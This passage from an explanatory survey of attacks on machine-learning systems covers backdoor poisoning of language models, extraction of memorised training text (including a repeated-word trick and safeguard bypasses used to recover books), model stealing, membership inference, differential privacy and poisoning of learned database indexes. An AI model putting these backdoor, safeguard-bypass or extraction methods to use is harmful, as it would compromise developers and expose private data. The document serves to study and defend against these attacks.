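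The researchers compared two triggers, a string of rare characters and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some organisations' machines. They wrote the poison either as conversations in which the assistant issued the command or as ordinary prose that stated the rule, for instance in a note about a software change. The prose worked far better. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned this way, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command for 92.7% of prompts containing an "anthropic" path, compared with 3.2% when the poison imitated conversations.

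These percentages count a prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Counted per try, the 92.7% rate drops to 50.9%. The rate for the rare string was 10.5% in 32 tries and 1.8% per try. The test prompts may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, and at least one asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running something was a natural answer. The researchers had removed such requests from the rare-string test. The poison still mattered in both cases, since models trained without it never issued the attacker's command.

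A share of 0.1% also meant about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the 2025 study. With only 250, Hu and colleagues recorded no successes at any model size. With 2,500 and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. Each of the results with 250 or 2,500 documents comes from a single training run. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the 2025 study, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as the earlier 250. Even with similar amounts of text, the attack was much weaker than the gibberish backdoor.

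### Later training can remove the poison

Developers train a language model in stages, so an attacker who poisons the first stage needs the effect to survive the later ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, but they did not test a realistic sequence of later stages.

The 2026 results differ on how much of a backdoor survives clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests gave an attack success rate above 90%, but clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged (92.0% before and 91.3% after), possibly because the preference data in both studies were about safe answers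 to harmful requests. Such data directly contradict a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but have little to do with one that produces a command to download a script.

Studies also disagree about how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The middle figure is the average of three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite for a subtler kind of poison. The researchers planted short texts that favoured one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%, but after clean fine-tuning the increase over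 an unpoisoned model was only 2.6 percentage points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. It isn't clear yet whether the studies differ because of the kind of behaviour, the wording of the poison or the later training. None of these models was close to the size of a leading commercial one.

### Getting poison into the training data

The experiments on language models above all put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider has to find a way to get it there, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study how, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and some still are. Each user downloads the images anew from those addresses. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve any image from the old address. At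 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

Someone who bought the expired domains could replace the images but not their captions. The researchers therefore simulated an attack using images whose captions already suited it, from domains costing $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. To check that people still downloaded the old image lists, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

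Their second method used Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The software that made the snapshots went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when it would reach a given article and edit the page just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even after an editor had reverted it.

Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. They also warned the maintainers, who added checks to six of the ten datasets to confirm that downloaded images match the originals. Three more datasets released after the paper first came out had no such checks.

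Research has since moved from particular sources to the web as a whole. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could use comment sections on ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a public web archive. When they replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of the inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text. About 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that a comment planted on a random page reaches the training data.

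At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to target about 190,000 pages, which an automated commenting program could plausibly manage. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, and many sites may block such programs. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study were more than a thousand tokens long and entirely under the attacker's control, so 250 comments may well not have the same effect. Developers also increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

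By the same calculation, a commenter could not realistically reproduce the strongest result of Hu and colleagues, because placing half a million documents would take attempts on about 380 million pages. Someone who runs their own websites might do better, but would still have to get past filters. The experiment bypassed these because the researchers added their documents to a collection that had already been filtered.

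Poisoning fine-tuning data takes far fewer examples, but the attacker needs access to data that developers usually keep private. Souly and colleagues suggest that someone could infiltrate the contractors who write it, and note that researchers have studied this route less. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep the poisoned share low, typically 5% or less, to avoid alerting the company that builds the model. This limit doesn't apply when the company itself is the attacker.

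Some published attacks need shares near or above that level. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Several image triggers did poorly when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, but all of them worked reliably at about 5%. The German backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* worked best at 30%. A contractor who supplies much of a company's fine-tuning data might be able to poison that much of it, but a stranger posting on the web almost certainly could not.

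## What does a learned component reveal about its data and about itself?

Evasion and poisoning make a learned component misbehave. An attacker can also leave it working normally and study its answers. The aim may be to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, to recover text that the model has memorised, or to copy the model. (Response times and explanations of decisions can leak information too, but these attacks need only ordinary answers.)

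### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Membership can be sensitive even when the attacker already has the record. For example, if researchers trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who finds that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person has that disease.

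Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest attack computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below some threshold. But some records are easy, and a model will have a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, got round this with an attack called LiRA, which estimates how models behave on that one record with and without training on it:

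1. The attacker trains many comparison models, known as shadow models, on data like the target's. Half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability $p$ it gives to the record's right answer, and converts it to $\log(p/(1-p))$. Values on this scale roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that did not.
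4. The attacker queries the target model and calculates how much likelier its value is under the first curve than under the second. If the ratio is high enough, the attacker decides that the record was a member.

Suppose the two curves have means of 6 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's value is 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6%. The ratio is then $e^3$, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For an easier record, the means might be 6 and 5.5. The same target value then gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. The simple attack would treat the two records alike because their loss is the same.

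### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Early studies mostly reported how often an attack guessed correctly on an equal mix of training-set members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show the problem with this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people are members and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, though only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

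The simple loss attack resembled the second. On a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it was right 60% of the time. But it found no members when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members.

False positives matter so much because members are usually a small minority. Take a population of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data:

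| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time about both groups | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| Finds 10.3% of members, with 0.1% false positives | 103 | 99 | 51% |
| Finds 2.7% of members, with 0.1% false positives | 27 | 99 | 21% |
| Finds 0.5% of members, with 0.1% false positives | 5 | 99 | 5% |

On an equal mix, the attack in the second row would be right only 55% of the time, so it would rank below the attack in the first row on average accuracy.

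The last three detection rates are real measurements from *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), which ran LiRA against three kinds of CIFAR-10 model. The first copied the 2021 set-up and was far more confident about its training images than about new ones. The second added ordinary techniques to reduce this kind of overfitting, and the third also started from a model already trained on a larger collection. The leak shrank by a factor of 20, and accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Careful training therefore seems to remove much of the problem without reducing accuracy, at least for models like these.

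Even those figures overstate what an attacker can achieve, because they rely on a threshold fitted to the target's own scores on known members. An outsider has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this, the false-positive rate rose and became much less predictable. Repeated runs also flagged rather different sets of records, so a single positive result is weak evidence about any one person. Attacks are still improving, though. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports raising the share of members found at low false-positive rates by over 25% compared with strong earlier methods.

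The main obstacle to running LiRA on language models is the compute needed to train shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured the probability that LiRA scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. For models trained once on each text, as is common in large training runs, this probability never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the probability from 0.620 to 0.744. This probability is an average, so a few texts could still be easy to identify as members.

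### Extracting memorised text

A language model can also reproduce parts of its training data word for word. Researchers call text memorised if the model's parameters encode it, and extracted if someone gets the model to output it. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with short strings from the internet and searched Google by hand for the model's outputs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team confirmed about 600 memorised sequences.

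Much of the difficulty in extracting training data was in checking whether a model's output was memorised. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on open models with public training data, and automatically searched that data for matches of at least 50 tokens. A billion tokens of output from each model contained between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorised sequences.

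ChatGPT at first seemed far safer. Its training as a conversational assistant meant that it no longer simply continued whatever text it received, and just 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a match. The researchers then found that asking it to repeat a single word over and over could make it lapse into unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. With $200 of queries through the ordinary paid interface, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. (Whether that makes the model itself personal data is a legal question.)

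A follow-up test suggests that the conversational training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers took 1,000 passages they had already extracted and prompted two models with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, while a related model without the conversational training completed 75%. A developer who asks a chatbot for its training data and gets nothing back has therefore learned very little about what it memorised.

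Later work recovered whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had only the access of a paying customer, and saw text but no probabilities. They supplied the opening sentence or two of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

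| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

This book was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily, and even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Newer models have since replaced all four. But the attack needed little skill, and it still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

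Memorisation can also spoil the tests that developers use to compare models. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, after finding that leading models reproduced its solutions almost exactly.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model that writes fluent English will sometimes produce a phrase from a book it has never seen. The usual standard for memorization is therefore a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, with the training data. Nasr and colleagues set it by comparing training data with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

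Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested shorter matches in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave an open model, OLMo 2 32B, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages written after its training. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. The model can't have memorised the later passages, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions from the training passages were just predictable text.

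*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that, after fine-tuning, commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the figure counts any matching run of five words. The experimenters also prompted the model with detailed summaries of each excerpt, which could give away some of the wording. They generated 100 versions of every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and every short match counted towards the total. Cooper co-authored the rival book-extraction study, but the objection is strong. The experimenters also ran no comparison on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great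 deal of memorised text.

Models also memorise text that an attacker could not, in practice, extract by sampling their outputs. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, Cooper and colleagues found books in which a 50-token passage counted as memorised even though the model would produce it at most once in $10^{21}$ tries. That is still far more often than it would produce comparable text it had not trained on. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can therefore detect that it memorised the passage.

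### Copying the model

Model extraction is easiest for a linear model. Suppose a detector has two features and returns the score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Suppose a detector computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. An attacker who submits the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) receives $b$, $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$. If the answers are −2, 1 and −1.5, then $b=-2$, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=0.5$, and the attacker has the whole model. With $n$ features this takes $n+1$ queries, or 10,001 for a detector with 10,000 features. If the detector returns a probability $p$, the attacker converts each one back to a score with $\log(p/(1-p))$. A detector that answers only "allow" or "block" reveals less, so the attacker has to search for inputs where the answer flips, which takes more queries.

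Nobody knows how to solve for all the parameters of a large language model this way, but its last layer is linear. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover that layer from OpenAI's models. The layer multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ to give a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(\text{prompt})$$

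Here $h$ is much smaller than $l$. In one version of the open model LLaMA, for example, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000. Every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$. The attacker collects the lists for many random prompts and counts how many are linearly independent. Once the attacker has $h$ independent lists, every new list is a combination of those, so the count stops growing at $h$. The same lists also determine $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

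OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each one's log-probability with that of the originally most likely token, and subtracted the boost. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the full list of scores.

For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, which had $h$ of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found $h$ for versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full last layer of those versions would cost $2,000 to $8,000 in queries, and did not attempt it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's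 interface for GPT-5 returns no token probabilities, while Google's for Gemini still gives the top 20.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. Most people who want to copy a commercial model care about what it can do, and they can copy that without its parameters by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

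Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to detect by examining accounts individually. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated accounts that send many similar prompts about the same narrow skill, and it shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

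The attribution rests on network addresses, account metadata and reports from industry partners, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and cites the case to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved the other companies' models. But distillation needs no flaw in the interface, because every useful answer is also a training example. Removing probabilities from the output makes the attack on the last layer more expensive, so it helps there, but it does little against distillation.

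### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about its training data, though it does nothing to stop someone copying the model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

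$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For membership inference, let $S$ be the set of all models for which an attacker would conclude that a certain record was in the training data. If $d$ contains the record and $d'$ does not, the left side is the chance that the attacker concludes this correctly, and the probability on the right is the chance that the attacker concludes it wrongly.

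With $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.74% of members, compared with the 10.3% that LiRA found on the overfitted CIFAR-10 model. In the population of 100,000, it would correctly flag at most about 7 people and wrongly flag 99. This limit holds for every possible attack. The protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 7$, the limit at the same false-positive rate is above 100%, so it no longer restricts how many members an attack can find.

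Two further properties make the definition practical. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an engineer can add up the privacy loss when several analyses use the same data, and no later computation on the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. So an attacker can query a finished model any number of times without exceeding the privacy-loss limit. Most real systems use a looser version of the definition that adds a tiny number $\delta$ to the right side of the inequality.

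The usual method of training with differential privacy caps each example's influence on every parameter update, then adds random noise. Both steps make learning harder. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method at Google to train a billion-parameter language model with a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. As of October 2025, it was the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The researchers tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorised text, but they did detect some in every earlier Gemma model they tested.

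VaultGemma's privacy protection came with much lower accuracy. The model scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion of short texts, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. Gemma 3 also used a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

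VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Applying the inequality once for each of seven copies raises the factor of 7.4 to the seventh power, about 1.2 million, which is too loose a bound to be useful. The guarantee weakens in the same way for someone whose details appear on many web pages. Developers who apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning leave a different gap, because the model may already have memorised private text during pretraining, and fine-tuning does not erase it.

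Differential privacy also does not hide facts that a model could learn even if any one person's record were removed. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain drug causes a rash, it can predict the rash for a patient who was never in the data.

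## What happens when learning is built into databases and other system software?

A learned system is system software, such as a database, that uses a model internally to run faster or use less memory. An attacker can study a chatbot or a spam filter through its answers, but nobody sees the answers of the model inside a learned system. In the systems discussed here, a bad prediction makes the reply slower or the program larger, but the reply is still correct. Attackers can therefore work indirectly, by slowing the system down, making it run out of memory, or using its response times to learn about other people's data.

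### Predicting where a record is

A database index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number. The usual kind is a B-tree, which arranges the keys in a tree of small sorted blocks. A lookup follows the tree down, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, whatever those keys are. But a B-tree can't take advantage of patterns in the keys. If customer numbers run 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps, the record for customer 5,000 is the 5,000th, so the database can find it without a tree.

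In 2018 Tim Kraska and four co-authors proposed using such patterns. A learned index fits a function that predicts a key's rank, which is its position in sorted order. It then searches near the predicted position for the record. Among 200 million keys, a search that halves the range at each step takes about 28 steps. If the prediction is never off by more than 128 positions, the search takes about 8 steps once the index has found the relevant part of its model.

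The PGM-index builds its model from straight lines called segments. Each segment covers a run of neighbouring keys and must predict every rank in that run to within a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$. The index uses as few segments as possible. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) reports that 200 million evenly spread user numbers from the YCSB benchmark needed only 663 segments at a tolerance of 128. The index took up about 0.01 MB, compared with about 14 MB for a B+-tree, a common kind of B-tree.

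ALEX, another learned index, is designed for data that keeps changing. It stores keys in arrays with gaps for new keys, and expands, splits or retrains parts of itself as they arrive.

### Which weaknesses does the model add?

Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learned-Database Systems Security*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2022 work, developed a framework for finding weaknesses that come from the use of a model. The relevant comparison is with the same system without one, and they point out that the difference can be subtle. Their two root causes, added information flows and lost worst-case guarantees, lead to three practical questions about any learned system:

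1. Whose data does the model learn from?
2. Whose requests do its predictions affect, and what can those people observe or measure?
3. How much time or memory can the worst possible data make the system use?

The first two questions matter most when customers who don't trust each other share a model, because one customer's data can then affect another's response times. A model that serves only one customer doesn't have this problem, though that customer can still be vulnerable if the data comes from outsiders, as it does for a map that anyone can edit. But an outsider who can add data but not run queries can measure far less.

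Researchers have attacked most types of database component that use learned models. The table draws partly on the overview by Sato, Aumüller and Matsui in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026).

| Part of the database | What the model predicts | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Where a key is in sorted order | Poisoning, memory exhaustion, timing |
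| Query optimiser | Which way of running a query is fastest | Revealing past queries |
| Cardinality estimator | How many rows a query will match | Poisoning |
| Index advisor | Which indexes are worth building | Poisoning |
| Bloom filter, a compact test of set membership | Whether an item is likely to be in the set | Poisoning, timing, altered inputs |
| Sketch, a compact way to count items | Which items occur often | Inputs that cause wrong counts |

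### BAO and past queries

Schuster and colleagues built working attacks on three of the weaknesses their framework had identified. One attack was on BAO, a learned query optimiser. A database can usually run the same query in several ways, called plans, for example by reading the tables in a different order. All the plans return the same records, but the slowest can take many times longer than the fastest. BAO generates plans by switching some options of PostgreSQL's ordinary optimiser on or off, uses a neural network to predict how long each plan would take, and chooses one. It then trains on the times it observes.

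BAO's choices therefore depend on past queries. Schuster and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to work out whether someone had run a particular query. This is a form of membership inference in which the sensitive record is the query itself. A law firm's search for a company's name might reveal a planned takeover, even if the attacker never sees the results.

Databases without learned models can leak similar information, because they answer a repeated query faster if its data is still cached. But the cached data usually disappears sooner than a query's influence on BAO's model.

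### Making ALEX run out of memory

Schuster and colleagues attacked ALEX by inserting keys that made the index's memory use grow exponentially, which crashed it within seconds. The attacker only needs to be able to add records and to know roughly the range of existing keys. In the settings that others later reused, the attack samples 1,000 keys to estimate their distribution, picks a random position, and inserts 10,000 consecutive keys just below it. It repeats the insertion at other positions until the index crashes or the attacker runs out of insertions.

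*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2024) describes an attack that usually takes far fewer keys, and explains the underlying fault. ALEX divides the range of possible keys among data nodes, and a parent node holds an array of pointers to them. If a data node becomes too slow to search or update, ALEX splits it by cutting its key range in half. The parent may then have to double its array to fit another pointer.

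Halving the range works well if the keys are spread across it. But suppose a node covers the values from 10 to 20 and contains 200 copies of the key 13. The attacker inserts one more copy, which pushes the node over its limit. ALEX halves the range, and all 201 copies end up in the node covering 10–15. That node is also over the limit, so ALEX halves its range to 12.5–15, then 12.5–13.75, and so on. No cut can separate identical keys, but each cut can double the length of the parent's array, and twenty doublings make it about a million times longer. ALEX limits a single array to 16 MB by default, but when an array reaches that size, ALEX adds another level to the tree and keeps splitting.

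Yang and colleagues compared the two attacks on an index that already held 10 million legitimate keys. The table shows how many insertions each attack needed to exhaust a machine's 64 GB of memory.

| Existing keys | Copies of one key | Runs of consecutive keys (Schuster and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined longitude and latitude | 428 | 2,069 |
| YCSB user numbers | 662 | 1,024 |
| Longitudes | 423 | 63 million |
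| Random keys, lognormal distribution | 526 | No crash after 200 million |

The success of the earlier attack therefore depended heavily on the data, because the consecutive keys had to land in a particular kind of node. The attack with duplicate keys worked on all four datasets, and extra memory gave little protection. On a machine with 256 GB, 472 insertions were enough to exhaust the memory, which would last about five minutes at the measured rate of 0.84 GB a second. The attacker can also mix these insertions with ordinary traffic to make them harder to notice. The attack requires an index that accepts duplicate keys, but many indexes have to, such as an index of customers by surname.

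Yang and colleagues found drawbacks in each fix they considered for ALEX. Splitting each node's keys into equal groups would separate the duplicates, but the simple linear models that direct lookups through the tree would no longer fit. Banning duplicates would make the index much less useful.

Yang and colleagues also tried expanding an overloaded node instead of splitting it. This stopped the memory attack but made another attack much worse, in which an attacker inserts dense runs of keys to make ALEX retrain its largest nodes repeatedly. On workloads with equal numbers of insertions and lookups, attackers who knew the keys or their approximate distribution cut the throughput of this modified ALEX, built for the experiment, by a factor of between 31 and 1,641. The same kind of attack slowed the unmodified index by a factor of about 2 to 12, although on two of the datasets the index ran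 out of memory before the researchers could measure its speed.

### Timing lookups in the PGM-index

The PGM-index has guaranteed limits on its size and lookup time, so it has no equivalent of ALEX's endless splitting, but Schuster and colleagues showed that it can still leak information. In their experiment, several users kept keys in one index. An attacker who looked up only their own keys could learn how other users' keys were distributed by timing the answers. The same method did not reveal this distribution when the keys were in a B-tree.

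The leak comes from the adaptation that makes the index efficient. The segments have to fit everyone's keys, so their number and position depend on how regular those keys are, and lookup time depends partly on the segments. In a B-tree, every lookup passes through the same number of levels, wherever the other keys are.

A distribution of keys reveals less than the records do, but it can still be sensitive. If the keys are transaction times, for example, a competitor could learn when a business is busiest. The experiment also shows that a limit on the worst lookup time does not protect privacy, because lookup times below the limit can still vary in a revealing way.

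### How two extra keys spoil a good line

Poisoning a learned index is unusual because the attacker doesn't need to insert any false values. In an example from Sato and colleagues, an index contains the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, which have ranks 1 to 7. The PGM-index looks for a line that keeps the largest error as small as possible:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_i\ |w x_i + b - r_i|$$

Here $x_i$ is a key, $r_i$ is its rank, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and height of the line. The line through the first and last points has a slope of 6/38. All the other points lie below it, and the furthest, key 15, is 1.21 ranks below. Lowering the line by half that distance balances the errors above and below, which reduces the largest error to 0.61, the smallest possible for any line.

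The attacker now inserts keys 33 and 34. Each new key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so key 37 moves from rank 6 to 8 and key 39 from 7 to 9. The slope of the line through the end points rises to 8/38. Key 32 still has rank 5, which leaves it 2.53 ranks below the line. Lowering the line by half that distance reduces the largest error to 1.26.

| Key | Rank before | Predicted before | Rank after | Predicted after |
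|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | −0.26 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.61 | 2 | 2.68 |
| 17 | 3 | 2.92 | 3 | 3.11 |
| 21 | 4 | 3.55 | 4 | 3.95 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.29 | 5 | 6.26 |
| 33 (added) | – | – | 6 | 6.47 |
| 34 (added) | – | – | 7 | 6.68 |
| 37 | 6 | 6.08 | 8 | 7.32 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.39 | 9 | 7.74 |

With a tolerance of 1, the index needed one segment before the attack and now needs two. An attacker who added keys one at a time, picking the best each time, would have missed this attack, because neither 33 nor 34 is the best single key to add.

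Sato and colleagues extended the method to full datasets of 200 million or 800 million keys. They added 10% more keys, chosen to force as many segments as possible at a tolerance of 128. On the YCSB user numbers, the number of segments rose from 663 to about 79,800, a factor of 120. On the other eight datasets, it rose by a factor of 1.46 to 24.5. Adding the same number of random keys had far less effect.

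The multiples are misleading on their own, because the largest ones come from data for which the original index was tiny. These are the sizes and average lookup times for three of the datasets:

| Data | PGM size, before and after | B+-tree size after | PGM lookup, before and after | B+-tree lookup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YCSB | 0.01 → 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.65 → 0.79 µs | 0.80 µs |
| Longitudes | 0.2 → 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB | 0.77 → 0.85 µs | 0.80 µs |
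| Amzn (800 million keys) | 4.2 → 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB | 0.80 → 0.96 µs | 0.95 µs |

Even after the attack, the PGM-index was about 6 to 13 times smaller than the B+-tree. In these cases the attacker removed the index's speed advantage but left most of its memory advantage. Lookups slowed by at most 22% on any real or benchmark dataset in the main results, because the time to find the right segment grows with the logarithm of the number of segments. Having 120 times as many segments adds only about seven halving steps to a search.

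Sato and colleagues also calculated a limit on how many segments any attacker with the same number of keys could produce. On every dataset, this limit was at most 1.92 times the number their own attack produced. For YCSB, that implies an index of roughly 2 MB at worst, which is still small.

The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows every legitimate key and the tolerance. Before the database builds the index, the attacker inserts poison keys, 20 million of them for a dataset of 200 million. Choosing them took between one and 15 hours on an ordinary processor, which is not much of an obstacle, but few outsiders would know all the keys. The attack still did substantial damage when the attacker guessed the wrong tolerance. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone who knew only the approximate distribution of the keys could practise on a copy, but they did not test this.

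### Poisoning before use and attacks during use

Static poisoning, in which the bad keys are present when the database builds the index, seems to have almost no effect on ALEX. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, added between 5% and 20% more keys, chosen to make the model's predictions as inaccurate as possible. Across four datasets, lookups took between 0.86 and 1.03 times as long as on the clean index. Some poisoned indexes were apparently faster than clean ones, so most of the variation was probably measurement noise.

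Jue then attacked ALEX while it was running, inserting keys in batches and timing lookups of the original keys after each batch. These lookups became up to 2.8 times slower. The slowdown often plateaued at a high level and didn't go away as the index adapted.

These results conflict less with those of Sato and colleagues than they first appear to. The factor of 120 refers to the number of segments, whereas Jue measured time, and by that measure the PGM-index lost only 22%. The two indexes also handle awkward data differently. The PGM-index must keep every prediction within its tolerance, so it adds segments. When ALEX makes an inaccurate prediction, it searches outward from the predicted position, and when it builds an index it can arrange its nodes to fit the keys present, including the poisoned ones. Jue's static tests also used at most 100,000 keys, so they can't rule out a larger effect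 in a large database.

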